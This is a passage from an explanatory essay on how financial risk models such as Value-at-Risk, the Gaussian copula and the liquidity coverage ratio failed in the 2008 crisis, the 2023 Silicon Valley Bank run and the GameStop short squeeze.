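Value-at-Risk (VaR) is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only with a small, stated probability over a stated period. If a bank's one-day 99% VaR is £10 million, it should lose more than £10 million on about one trading day in a hundred, which is two or three days a year.

A bank can estimate VaR by applying the price changes from each of the last 500 trading days to the portfolio it holds today. The worst 1% of the results are five losses, so the fifth-largest loss is the 99% VaR. Alternatively, the bank can assume that daily returns follow a normal curve and multiply their standard deviation by 2.33.

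Both methods assume that the near future will resemble the recent past. Suppose a £100 million portfolio has had a daily standard deviation of 0.5%, which gives a VaR of about £1.2 million. If the standard deviation rises to 2%, losses will exceed that figure on more than one day in four until the bank's data reflect the change.

VaR estimates are rough even in easy cases. Danielsson (2009), in *The myth of the riskometer*, describes a VaR estimate for shares in a single company, IBM, that was accurate only to within about 30% either way.

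VaR also does not measure the size of the losses beyond it. Suppose a trader makes £100,000 on most days but loses £50 million on one day in 1,000, on average. The trader's 99% VaR shows no loss, because losses occur on fewer than one day in a hundred. The same is true of a bank with ten such traders whose bad days are independent. If it hires an eleventh, the chance that at least one has a bad day passes 1%, and the VaR jumps to £49 million.

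### How tranches work

Banks used the Gaussian copula mainly for collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). To create a CDO, a bank pools many loans or bonds and sells claims on the payments, divided into tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, the mezzanine tranche takes the next, and the senior tranche loses money only after losses have used up the other two.

*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2009) explains the effect with two bonds that each have a 10% chance of default. The junior tranche pays nothing if either bond defaults, and the senior tranche pays nothing only if both do. The senior tranche has a 1% chance of paying nothing if the bonds are independent, but if they always default together the chance is 10%, so the tranche is no safer than the bonds.

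By pooling many risky loans, a bank could turn them into a small amount of very risky debt and a large amount of apparently safe "senior" debt. Rating agencies gave their top grade, AAA, to about 60% of structured products, compared with less than 1% of corporate bond issues. But senior investors could lose money if very many borrowers defaulted at once, and the chance of that depends on how strongly defaults are correlated.

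### The Gaussian copula

A copula is a function that joins probability distributions into one joint distribution. Actuaries had used copulas to price pensions for married couples, because the death of one spouse raises the other's risk of dying. David X. Li, who had trained as an actuary, saw that companies' defaults posed a similar problem. In *On Default Correlation* (Li, 2000), he rejected the assumption that defaults are independent, because they rise in recessions, and proposed using a copula to link different borrowers' default times.

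Li's main example was the Gaussian copula, which takes its pattern of dependence from the normal distribution. For two borrowers with default probabilities p₁ and p₂:

P(both default) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(p₁), Φ⁻¹(p₂); ρ)

Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, and Φ₂ is the probability that two such variables with correlation ρ both fall below their given values. The modeller can estimate each borrower's default probability separately and then link them through ρ.

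A common version gives each borrower i a score that represents the value of its assets:

Zᵢ = √ρ M + √(1−ρ) εᵢ

M is a factor that affects every borrower, such as the state of the economy, and εᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and each εᵢ is independent of M and of the other εs. The borrower defaults if Zᵢ falls below Φ⁻¹(p), which is −1.645 when p is 5%.

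The mathematician Oldrich Vasicek had already solved this model for a very large pool of similar loans, as MacKenzie and Spears (2014) recount in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*. In such a pool individual luck cancels out, so the default rate depends only on M:

default rate = Φ((Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ M) / √(1−ρ))

Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. M falls below −3.09 once in 1,000 cases. With p = 5% and ρ = 0.2, M = −3.09 gives a default rate of Φ(−0.294), or 38%.

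| Correlation ρ between borrowers' scores | Correlation between their defaults | Default rate exceeded once in 1,000 cases | Chance that more than 20% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5% | none |
| 0.05 | 0.012 | 16% | about 1 in 9,000 |
| 0.2 | 0.058 | 38% | about 1 in 43 |

The average default rate is 5% in every row. Suppose the senior tranche loses money only if more than 20% of the loans default. When ρ rises from 0.05 to 0.2, such a loss becomes about 200 times as likely, and the variance floor means that adding more loans to the pool does not help. Yet the correlation between the defaults themselves rises only from about 0.01 to 0.06, a difference that is very hard to detect in a few years of data.

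### Why the Gaussian copula has no tail dependence

In the Gaussian copula, outcomes become almost unconnected as they get more extreme. If the correlation ρ is 0.2, when one borrower's score is in its worst 5%, another's is also in its worst 5% about 10% of the time. For the worst 0.1%, this probability is only 0.7%. For any ρ below 1, it falls towards zero as the threshold gets more extreme.

When one score falls t standard deviations below average, the other's expected fall in the model is only ρt. To match the first, the second must fall a further (1−ρ)t through its own independent variation. That gap widens as t grows, and large deviations are extremely rare under a normal curve, so a matching fall becomes increasingly unlikely.

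Other copulas do have tail dependence. In *The Devil is in the Tails*, Donnelly and Embrechts (2010) drew 5,000 pairs of values from a Gaussian copula and 5,000 from a Gumbel copula, both with a correlation of about 0.7. Both values exceeded 2 in 43 Gaussian pairs and 70 Gumbel pairs, and both exceeded 3 in one Gaussian pair and five Gumbel pairs.

### Predicted and actual losses

UBS should have had losses beyond its 99% VaR on two or three days a year, but it had nearly 30 such days in 2007 and about 50 in 2008. CDO ratings were even further off. Standard & Poor's had estimated that a AAA-rated CDO tranche had a 0.12% chance of defaulting within five years, but about 28% defaulted, according to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise*.

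AAA-rated securities that banks made directly from mortgages did much better. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig found that those issued up to 2008 without government backing had lost only about 2.3% on average by 2013. The worst losses were on CDOs that banks had built by pooling and slicing the riskier tranches of mortgage securities again. Citigroup lost $34 billion on these mortgage CDOs, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

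Coval and colleagues showed why the second round of slicing mattered so much. They simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds, each bond with a 5% chance of default, and then built a second CDO from the pools' mezzanine tranches. When they raised the chance of default to 10%, the expected payment on the original senior tranches fell by only 0.01%. A tranche of the second CDO that had qualified for a AAA rating lost half its expected payment. (They call their baseline correlation 0.20, but their results fit a ρ of about 0.04 in the formula above.)

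This simulation understated the second CDO's risk because it assumed that defaults in different pools were unrelated. Suppose a mezzanine tranche fails when more than 10% of the loans in a large pool default. With p = 5% and ρ = 0.05, that happens about 4% of the time. If 40 such pools were independent, the chance that ten or more of their mezzanine tranches failed would be about 1 in 500,000. If one national housing market drives all the pools, all 40 tranches fail together about 4% of the time, because the first round of pooling has already averaged out the borrowers' individual luck and left only the shared risk.

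The rating agencies assumed some correlation between these tranches, but treated them much like ordinary companies. In 2001 Standard & Poor's set the correlation between two securities of the same type, such as two based on subprime mortgages, at 0.3, the same as for two companies in one industry. MacKenzie and Spears (2014) report this in *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* and note that the agencies had little data to estimate the correlation.

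### Was the formula to blame?

In the Wired article *Recipe for Disaster*, Salmon (2009) blamed Li's formula for the losses and said bankers had largely ignored warnings about its limits. Donnelly and Embrechts reject this account. They argue that the misuse of mathematics was at worst a partial cause of the crisis, and that many academics and practitioners had exposed the model's flaws beforehand. They do think the model was too simple, partly because it leaves out the economic causes of default, which makes stress testing harder.

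MacKenzie and Spears drew on 114 interviews with people in the market. Before the crisis, they spoke to eight "quants", the banks' mathematical modellers, and five gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula. Four were critical, including two who had made important contributions to it. The fifth defended it as convenient but accepted that it underestimated extreme events.

Quants kept using the model because other people in the bank relied on it. A trader who sold a ten-year CDO wanted to count the expected profit immediately because that year's bonus depended on it. Accountants, who trusted the model that other banks used, allowed this only if the trader could value the deal credibly. A monthly survey also showed each bank how far its prices were from everyone else's. One quant explained that a trader with a better model would seem to be losing money as long as the rest of the market used the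 old one.

These traders' desks sometimes lost a billion dollars, but it takes $20–50 billion to bring down a global bank. Losses on that scale came from mortgage CDOs, which many banks barely modelled. When MacKenzie asked a senior manager at a firm that ran such CDOs which correlation model it had used, he got "a blank stare"; the firm had relied on the ratings.

The rating agencies estimated default rates from past records. For subprime mortgages, those records began in the 1990s and covered only one mild recession and a long rise in house prices. House prices then fell by more than a quarter nationally. Coval and colleagues conclude that defaults were more frequent than the agencies assumed and that investors recovered less from each one. They also conclude that defaults were likely to be highly correlated because the mortgages came from overlapping places and dates.

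People could also profit from these errors. Moody's earned 44% of its revenue in 2006 from rating structured products. CDO issuers could download the agencies' software, and two people told MacKenzie and Spears that they had run programs to find the highest-yielding pool that would still earn AAA ratings. A model's overestimates and underestimates of loan risk may cancel out in a random pool, but they do not in one chosen for its high yield and good rating, because the search favours loans whose risk the model underestimates.

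Poor data and bad incentives explain the mortgage losses better than the Gaussian copula does. A copula with tail dependence would have shown a higher risk of many defaults happening together for the same correlation ρ, but the rating agencies would still have had to guess ρ, and issuers would still have searched for errors in those guesses.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, many funds that used statistical rules to buy some shares and bet against others suffered record losses. Mortgages cannot directly explain these losses, because the funds traded ordinary shares. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, suggest that at least one large fund sold its holdings quickly, possibly because a lender had demanded more collateral. Its trades moved prices against other funds with similar portfolios, which then had to sell too.

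Khandani and Lo simulated a simple strategy of this kind. It lost nearly 7% in three days and regained most of that on the fourth. A fund that had borrowed enough to invest four times its own capital would have lost more than a quarter of that capital and might have had to sell before the recovery.

Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, said that the bank had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Under a normal distribution, the probability of even one such day is less than 10^-137, so it is much more likely that the model was wrong.

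Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction records to trace the selling to two bursts, one lasting 45 minutes on 1 August and the other from the opening of trading until 1 p.m. on 6 August. From 8 August, firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares also withdrew some of their money, so each sale moved prices further. The explanation fits the sudden losses and the quick recovery, but it rests on simulated portfolios, and Khandani and Lo call their conclusions conjectures.

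### Endogenous risk

Danielsson and Shin (2002) had described this kind of danger five years earlier in *Endogenous risk*. Endogenous risk comes from shocks that arise and grow within a system, rather than from outside shocks. They argued that it does the most damage in financial markets, and gave the 1987 stock market crash as an example. In *Endogenous and Systemic Risk*, Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand (2011) describe a loop in which traders act on the risk they perceive, and their actions help determine the actual risk.

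VaR limits can create such a loop. Suppose a bank may not let its daily 99% VaR exceed £100 million. If prices have a daily standard deviation of 1%, it can hold assets worth about £4.3 billion. If the standard deviation doubles, it can hold only half as much, so it has to sell £2.15 billion. The market might easily absorb that sale, but if 20 banks have the same assets and the same limit, they all have to sell at once, for a total of £43 billion. Prices fall and become more volatile, VaR rises again, and the banks have to sell more. Like the data centres in Virginia, each bank is following a rule that makes sense for it individually.

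The market for CDOs of corporate debt had a warning in May 2005, when Standard & Poor's cut the ratings of General Motors and Ford to junk. MacKenzie and Spears were told that one large hedge fund then tried to get out of a trade that many others had made. Prices moved against the others, who tried to get out too. On some days the standard copula models could not match market prices with any value of ρ. No major firm went bankrupt from the losses, and the banks kept using the models.

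### The Lucas critique

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a statistical pattern observed under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their decisions when the policy changes. This argument, known as the Lucas critique, applies to any model that influences the people it describes.

Mortgage ratings helped to change the default patterns on which they were based. A lender that expects to keep a loan for 30 years has a strong reason to check the borrower's income, and past default rates partly reflected those checks. Once lenders could sell risky loans into highly rated securities, they had less reason to check, and Donnelly and Embrechts cite evidence that lending standards fell. A borrower with a given credit score was then more likely to default than an earlier borrower with the same score.

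Danielsson (2000), in *The Emperor has no Clothes*, made a similar argument about VaR, since market data depend on how traders behave. Danielsson (2003) also warned that new international rules tying a bank's capital to its measured risk could make the whole banking system less stable.

Using a model can also make it more accurate for a while. From the mid-1970s, traders used the Black–Scholes formula to find options that seemed too cheap or too expensive. Their trades brought prices closer to the formula for about a decade, according to MacKenzie and Spears. A hedging strategy based on the formula then played some part in the crash of 1987. So a long record of accurate predictions may not show that a model is reliable, because its users may be producing the accuracy.

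Lucas's remedy was to model people's aims and constraints and predict from those how they would respond to a new policy. This could in principle rescue a safety guarantee, but it requires a theory of how individuals decide, and the main attraction of aggregate regularities is that they require no such theory.

### What regulators changed

The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, first required banks to calculate an additional VaR using data from a period of severe stress. It then replaced VaR with expected shortfall in a larger reform called the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB). A 97.5% expected shortfall is the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days. For the trader who loses £50 million on one day in 1,000, expected shortfall is about £1.9 million, while the 99% VaR shows no loss.

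If returns follow a normal curve, a 97.5% expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations, almost the same as the old VaR. The two measures differ when extreme losses are larger than a normal curve implies. But expected shortfall still depends on the data, and there is a 61% chance that a 500-day record contains none of the trader's bad days. In that case, expected shortfall also shows no loss.

Stress tests depend less on past frequencies. A regulator describes a severe recession, and each bank has to show that it would have enough capital to survive. In the Federal Reserve's 2025 scenario, house prices fell by about a third and unemployment reached 10%. Nobody has to estimate how likely this is, so the test can include a national fall in house prices even if banks believe one won't happen. But the regulator usually fixes the path of prices in advance, which leaves out most of the effect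 of banks selling the same assets together.

American law now also generally requires firms that package loans to keep at least 5% of the risk, which gives them a reason to care about the loans' quality. Congress told regulators to stop relying on credit ratings in their own rules, although many investors still use the ratings.

The trading-book reform is still unfinished in 2026. The latest American proposal has no deadline, according to *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026), and it is milder than the earlier version. The European Commission is also preparing permanent changes, partly so that European banks can compete with American ones (Wilkes, 2026, *European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*).

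Expected shortfall applies only to trading desks that use a bank's own models, and few desks may do so. *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve* (Wood, 2026) reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS, which already follow the new rules, chose the regulators' standard formula instead. Risk managers expect the planned changes to increase the use of internal models only slightly (Wilkes, 2026, *FRTB revamp won’t restore models to past glory, risk managers say*).

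The standard formula deals with uncertain correlations more cautiously than the CDO models did, because a bank must calculate its capital with low, medium and high correlations and use the largest result. But *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reports that dealers in Europe want a new correlation parameter that would recognise the benefit of holding different types of asset. That benefit is real in ordinary markets but tends to shrink in a crisis, when investors sell whatever they can.

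None of these rules does much to reduce endogenous risk, and a standard formula could increase it by giving every bank the same reason to sell. Clearing houses' demands for collateral can have a similar effect, as they did on brokers in January 2021. AI systems could also have this effect if they give many investors the same advice.

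## Can liquidity rules protect a bank from a run?

Rules such as expected shortfall deal with losses on what a bank owns. A bank can also fail because too many depositors want their money at once, even if its investments would eventually repay everyone. Since the 2008 crisis, regulators have required large banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The required amount depends on an assumption about how much each type of depositor will withdraw.

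### Why banks can lend out deposits

A bank lends money for years but lets its depositors withdraw at any time. On ordinary days this works because people withdraw for unrelated reasons, such as a house purchase or a tax bill. Suppose 100,000 customers have £10,000 each, and each has a 1% chance of emptying the account on a given day. About 1,000 will do so each day, give or take 31. The bank could meet nearly any day's withdrawals with £12 million in cash, 1.2% of its deposits, and lend out the rest. That calculation assumes customers decide independently, but they have a strong reason to care what other depositors do.

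### The Diamond–Dybvig model

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, showed how a sound bank can suffer a run. Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, gives a numerical example. Each of 100 people has $1 to invest. The investment pays $2 if held to the end, but only $1 if ended halfway through. Everyone knows that 25 of them will need their money early, but nobody knows yet which 25.

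A bank can spread this risk. It takes all $100 and promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 people who need money withdraw, the bank pays out $32. The remaining $68 doubles to $136, so each of the 75 who waited gets $1.81. Cautious people prefer this to investing alone because it gives them more when they need the money most.

If a share *f* of depositors withdraws early, each person who waits gets:

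2(1 − 1.28f) / (1 − f)

| Share withdrawing early | Payment for waiting |
|---|---|
| 25% | $1.81 |
| 50% | $1.44 |
| 56.25% | $1.28 |
| 70% | $0.69 |
| 79% or more | nothing |

A depositor who can wait should do so if fewer than 56.25% of the others are likely to withdraw, because waiting then pays more than $1.28. Above that point, the depositor should withdraw too. If everyone withdraws, the bank can pay 78 people in full and the other 22 get nothing, but joining the queue is still better than waiting, because the bank will have no money left.

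The model therefore has two equilibria, meaning outcomes in which nobody would gain by being the only one to act differently. In one, 25 people withdraw, and in the other, all 100 do. The bank could rule out the second by paying only $1 for early withdrawals, but its customers would then do no better than if they invested on their own.

Withdrawals in calm periods are almost useless for estimating the risk of a run, just as workers' absence records are for estimating the risk of a strike. In this model, exactly 25% of a bank's depositors could withdraw early in every period for 50 years, and the bank would still be as exposed to a run as on its first day.

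A run requires a large change in expectations, from 25% of depositors withdrawing to more than 56%, so Diamond argues that it needs a signal that nearly all depositors see and believe the others have seen. A false newspaper story can be enough, because readers who know it is false may still expect others to act on it. He adds that a bank should have a big lobby, because passers-by may mistake a queue in the street for a run.

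### Panic or bad news?

A run may also be a simple response to losses. If the investment in the example is worth only $1.30 at the end instead of $2, those who wait get $1.18 even when just 25 people withdraw early. Each person is then better off withdrawing early, no matter what the others do. The same is true whenever the final value is below about $1.41. Above that, the outcome depends on what people expect others to do.

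*Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time* (Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner, 2024) cites evidence for the second explanation from Baron, Verner and Xiong, who studied nearly 150 years of banking crises and found that losses tended to cause panics, not the reverse. The paper's own evidence, from American payment records for March 2023, supports both explanations. It counts a run wherever a bank's net outflow on one day exceeded five standard deviations of its usual level. Of the 663 banks analysed, 22 had runs, and only two of those 22 failed that month.

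Banks with less capital and more uninsured deposits were more likely to suffer a run. But many banks with worse finances had no run, and a regulator with perfect accounts for every bank would still have picked them out as at risk. Runs were also much more likely at banks with publicly traded shares, whose price all depositors can watch. On Friday 10 March, most of the outflows came after regulators announced the failure of Silicon Valley Bank. Weak finances seem to have made certain banks vulnerable, and public news seems to have determined when depositors withdrew their money.

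### The liquidity coverage ratio

The Basel Committee set its main defence against runs, the liquidity coverage ratio (LCR), in 2013:

LCR = high-quality liquid assets / net cash outflows assumed over 30 days

The ratio must normally be at least 100%. Liquid assets are mainly cash, deposits at the central bank and government bonds. The Committee gives an assumed withdrawal rate for each type of deposit, and a bank may offset these withdrawals with some of the payments it expects to receive. The table applies the main rates to an imaginary bank with £100 billion of deposits.

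| Type of deposit | Assumed withdrawals in 30 days | Amount held | Assumed outflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, insured deposits from households | 5% | £60bn | £3bn |
| Other household deposits | 10% | £20bn | £2bn |
| Uninsured business accounts for payroll and similar services | 25% | £8bn | £2bn |
| Other uninsured deposits from non-financial companies | 40% | £10bn | £4bn |
| Other deposits from financial firms | 100% | £2bn | £2bn |

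This bank needs £13 billion of liquid assets if it expects no incoming payments. (National regulators may set different rates. Some countries use 3% for the safest household deposits.)

The LCR's guarantee depends on a model of withdrawals. If withdrawals stay within these rates, the bank can pay, however closely its depositors' decisions are correlated. The proof about traffic lights similarly holds for any arrivals within a set limit. But a bank can't hold back withdrawals, as a signal on a motorway ramp holds back cars, without breaking its main promise. The rates also have no stated probability of being exceeded, so nobody can work out from a ratio of 100% how often to expect a failure.

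The assumed deposit outflow rates looked cautious compared with the runs of 2008. Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, lost $16.7 billion in deposits, roughly 9% of its total, in its last ten days or so.

### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and the venture capital funds that invest in them. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when those companies were raising large sums. According to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its review of the failure, the bank put the new deposits mainly into long-term securities. More than 90% of the deposits were uninsured, because US deposit insurance covers only $250,000 per depositor at each bank. The ten largest accounts held $13.3 billion.

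When interest rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value and the bank's customers began to spend their savings. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, SVB announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and planned to raise more than $2 billion in new capital. Silvergate, a bank that served cryptocurrency firms, said the same day that it was closing. The Fed's inspector general (Federal Reserve OIG, 2023) partly blames SVB's poor explanation of the plan for the run that followed.

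On Thursday, venture capital funds told the companies they had invested in to move their money, and customers withdrew $42 billion, about 24% of the deposits the bank had held at the end of 2022. By the close of business, its cash balance was nearly $1 billion below zero. Managers expected another $100 billion of withdrawals on Friday, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, and California's regulator closed the bank that morning. Actual and expected withdrawals over the two days came to about 82% of the end-2022 deposits, while the LCR assumes that even uninsured companies withdraw no more than 40% in a month.

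On Sunday the government guaranteed every deposit at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. SVB's failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to PYMNTS's *SVB’s Collapse Cost $16 Billion, and Fed’s Watchdog Wants to Know Why*.

### Would the full ratio have saved it?

SVB did not have to meet the LCR. Congress relaxed the law in 2018, and in 2019 regulators exempted most banks of its size from the ratio. The Federal Reserve later estimated that SVB would have passed the reduced version for mid-sized banks in February 2023, with a ratio of 102.5%. It would have failed the full version, with 91% in December 2022 and 83% in February 2023. Those ratios correspond to shortfalls of about $8 billion and $14 billion in liquid assets.

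Those February figures imply that a compliant SVB would have had roughly $80 billion of liquid assets. That would have covered Thursday's withdrawals but not Friday's as well, since the two days totaled $142 billion. Even this assumes the bank could have turned all of those assets into cash overnight.

The Fed's case for the rule depends more on how it might have changed the bank before the run. A bank subject to the full LCR must practise selling its liquid assets and publish its ratio every quarter, so managers might have dealt with the problem in 2022. This is plausible but hard to test. SVB was already failing its own internal liquidity test, and its managers had not corrected the shortfall. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* disputes the blame the Fed places on the looser rules and points to inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate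 rises. *Fed’s Bowman says new external review of Silicon Valley Bank failure underway* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that the Fed has since hired outside reviewers to examine the failure again.

A bank can meet the LCR requirement and still fail, as Credit Suisse did. It reported an average LCR of about 150% in mid-March 2023, after customers had withdrawn 138 billion Swiss francs in the last quarter of 2022. Within days it needed emergency loans from the Swiss central bank, and the government arranged its sale to UBS.

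### Speed and concentration

SVB's depositors could have emptied the bank without panicking. A company with $10 million in its account would have had $9.75 million uninsured. If there were a 1% chance that the bank would fail and uninsured depositors would lose 10%, the company's expected loss would be $9,750, while a wire transfer costs perhaps $30. The company might also be unable to pay its staff while regulators sorted out the accounts, so even a small doubt justified moving the money.

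The payment records show that large depositors caused the other runs too. Cipriani and colleagues found that the value of payments leaving the affected banks rose much more than the number of payments. Some banks lost 10% of their assets in a day. Activity on the run days looked almost normal in the system that mostly carries smaller payments, such as households' payments.

Concentrating deposit decisions among a few decision-makers does not produce a run by itself. Suppose 20 investment funds each control the deposits of 50 companies, all deposits are equal, and each fund independently withdraws its companies' money with probability 10% in a given week. The chance that more than 40% of the deposits leave that week is only about 1 in 17,000. If alarming news raises every fund's probability to 60% in one week out of 1,000, the overall weekly chance rises to about 1 in 1,000. Having few decision-makers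 makes a run faster, since 20 people can speak to one another in an afternoon, but most of the risk comes from the shared news.

Cipriani and colleagues cite the economist Jonathan Rose, who notes that wire transfers have allowed large, fast runs since at least 1984, when depositors fled Continental Illinois. By 2023, people could hear about a problem and act on it from a phone more quickly than before. AI agents that move deposits for their owners could further shorten the time between a problem emerging and depositors reacting.

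### How much did social media add?

Patrick McHenry, then chairman of the House Financial Services Committee, called SVB's failure "the first Twitter fueled bank run". According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank execs and itself in bank failure* (2023), the Fed also said in its review that social media played a role in the run, which took hours, while the runs of 2008 had taken days.

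The main statistical evidence comes from Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023), in *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*. They ranked banks by how much Twitter users had discussed them before the run. Shares in the top third fell 6.6 percentage points more during the run than shares in other banks. Losses on securities and the level of uninsured deposits did not explain the difference. Banks with more Twitter exposure also tended to lose more uninsured deposits that quarter. Discussing the paper, Tzur-Ilan (2023) notes that heavy Twitter traffic predicted share-price falls from hour to hour, especially at banks with riskier finances.

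These results are suggestive, but share prices are a poor measure of withdrawals. Cipriani and colleagues found that only nine of the 30 banks whose shares fell by more than 20% had a run. Twitter users may also have talked most about banks that served technology companies, which may be quicker to leave for other reasons. Much of the advice to leave SVB was sent in emails and private group chats rather than public posts. Social media probably helped depositors learn that others were leaving, but nobody has separated its effect from that of a small community of businesspeople who already knew one another.

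### Removing the reason to run

In Diamond and Dybvig's model, a bank can prevent a run by promising to stop withdrawals once 25 people have withdrawn. Those who wait are then sure of $1.81, so nobody joins a run and the bank never has to use the limit. This works like the admission limit at a football ground, because the bank directly controls how many people withdraw. But if 30 people turn out to need their money early, five of them cannot get it. American banks regularly suspended withdrawals before the 1930s, and the practice was very unpopular.

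Deposit insurance removes the reason to run without closing the bank. If the government guarantees $1.28 to those who withdraw and $1.81 to those who wait, each depositor can ignore what the others do. A government can make that promise believable because it can raise taxes, whereas a private insurer would need huge reserves. In the simplest version of the model, the guarantee costs nothing because it prevents the run that the government would have to pay for. The number of countries with explicit schemes rose from 20 to 87 in the two decades after the paper appeared, according to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is sceptical of the paper's influence.

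Small depositors stayed calm in March 2023, which fits this account, though Cipriani and colleagues caution that households might have begun slower runs if the government had not stepped in. The weekend guarantee covered only the two failed banks, and 19 banks had runs the following Monday.

The basic model leaves out a drawback of deposit insurance. Insured depositors have no reason to avoid a reckless bank, so its managers can take more risk with other people's money. Diamond and Dybvig therefore expected governments to combine insurance with regulation. Raising the insurance limit for large companies would give them less reason to watch their banks, which would weaken one remaining check on risk-taking. That check did little in SVB's case, since the bank had published its losses on securities months before most depositors reacted.

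A central bank can also stop a run by lending against assets that a bank cannot sell quickly at a fair price. Diamond and Dybvig found this equivalent to deposit insurance only when the assets carry no risk. Depositors can still run if they doubt that the central bank will lend, but if it must always lend, banks can all take the same interest-rate risk and expect to be rescued together. In 2023, SVB failed after taking that kind of risk, and the Fed set up an emergency programme to lend against securities at face value instead of their lower market price.

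### What a liquidity buffer does

A liquidity buffer gives managers and regulators time to find a buyer, arrange a loan or reassure depositors. At the pace of Washington Mutual's run, the £13 billion in the example would last about two weeks. At the pace of SVB's first day, it would run out before the bank closed. A buffer large enough to repay everyone would remove the reason to run, but it would leave the bank with almost nothing to lend.

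A bank also cannot lend the money in its buffer to businesses or house buyers. Banks tend to hold more than the minimum. The largest global banks had an average LCR of 136%, according to Mok (2025), *Chinese banks drive global G-Sib liquidity coverage ratio to two-year low*. They may be reluctant to use the buffer in a crisis, because a falling ratio could alarm depositors. The British economist Charles Goodhart compared such rules to one requiring a taxi to always be at the station, so that the last taxi can never take a passenger.

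The banks that survived the runs of March 2023 did not use their buffers as the rule expects. Cipriani and colleagues found that these banks' holdings of securities did not change. All the survivors borrowed from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders, and some also borrowed from the Fed. By the end of June the average survivor had recovered its lost deposits, but it had to pay much higher interest to attract them.

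### Changes since 2023

In February 2026, American regulators withdrew their guidance on the LCR and said they would later seek comments on new rules, but they did not change the requirements themselves (ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies rescind Liquidity Coverage Ratio rule FAQs*, 2026). The main proposal is to give banks credit for what they could borrow from the discount window, the Fed's standing facility for lending to banks. In October, Bautzer (2026), in *Imminent US shake-up of LCR slated to include discount window*, described this change as imminent.

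In 2023 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) favoured higher deposit insurance limits for the accounts that businesses use for payments, which would need an act of Congress. It now proposes to abolish a rule that requires the largest banks to be able to identify their insured depositors within 24 hours of failing, because it believes its own systems can identify them. Quick identification matters because insured depositors may still run if they expect to wait weeks for their money. Comments on the proposal are due by 4 January 2027, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026).

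Banks survived in 2023 by borrowing, and the ratio would reflect this better if it counted the discount window. Counting the window would also encourage banks to prepare collateral in advance, which SVB had largely failed to do. But banks avoid the window because borrowing from it can look like a sign of trouble. The FDIC's chair, Travis Hill, said in June that this problem remained unsolved (Ni, 2026, *FDIC floats counting discount window borrowing toward liquidity*). Jeffrey Lacker, a former president of the Richmond Fed, thinks it "unwise" to count unused borrowing capacity (Koroes, 2026, *Former Richmond Fed chief to oppose discount window reform*). If counting the window leads banks to hold fewer liquid assets, the ratio will protect them only if they are willing to borrow as soon as a run begins.

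## What happens when people coordinate against a model, as in the GameStop squeeze?

In January 2021, many people bought shares in GameStop, an American chain of video-game shops, because they knew a rising price would hurt the hedge funds that had bet against it. They intended that harm, whereas Silicon Valley Bank's failure was a side effect of depositors wanting their money back. A risk model fitted to past prices has no data on people who have studied a fund's position and chosen the trade that will cost it most.

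### Short selling and short squeezes

A short seller borrows shares, sells them, and hopes to buy them back more cheaply before returning them. Someone who sells a borrowed share at $20 makes $15 if the price falls to $5 and loses $280 if it rises to $300. The most they can make is $20, but their losses have no limit.

A rising price also makes a short seller's bet bigger. A fund that is short a million shares owes $20 million at a price of $20 and $100 million at $100, and its lenders demand more collateral as the debt grows. In a short squeeze, some short sellers buy shares to close their positions, which pushes the price higher and forces others to do the same. Banks with Value-at-Risk limits face a similar loop, except that they have to sell rather than buy.

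Short interest is the number of shares that investors have sold short, usually given as a percentage of tradable shares. It can exceed 100% because, as Interactive Brokers explains, brokers can lend the same shares more than once. Suppose a company has 100 tradable shares. Their owners lend 60 to short sellers, who sell them to new owners. The new owners' brokers lend 50 of those, and the borrowers sell them again. Short sellers now owe 110 shares.

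GameStop's short interest was about 109% at the end of 2020, according to Vice. Even at that level, short sellers can return every share they borrowed, because one can buy a share and return it, and another can then buy the same share. But they need owners who are willing to sell, and owners who know this may hold out for a higher price.

### The events of January 2021

GameStop's shares fell as low as $2.57 in April 2020. An investor named Keith Gill thought the company was worth more, and since 2019 he had posted updates about his GameStop holding on WallStreetBets, a Reddit forum about risky trading. In October 2020 another user posted a video explaining how a short position held by the hedge fund Melvin Capital could set off a squeeze.

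*From Reddit to Wall Street* (Lucchini, Aiello and colleagues, 2021) gives a timeline of what followed. On 11 January GameStop announced new directors with online retail experience, and on 14 January the price jumped 57%. On 19 January Citron Research, a website run by a well-known short seller, predicted the price would fall and called the buyers "suckers at this poker game". The forum's users began the squeeze on 22 January, and on 26 January Elon Musk tweeted "Gamestonk!!" with a link to the forum.

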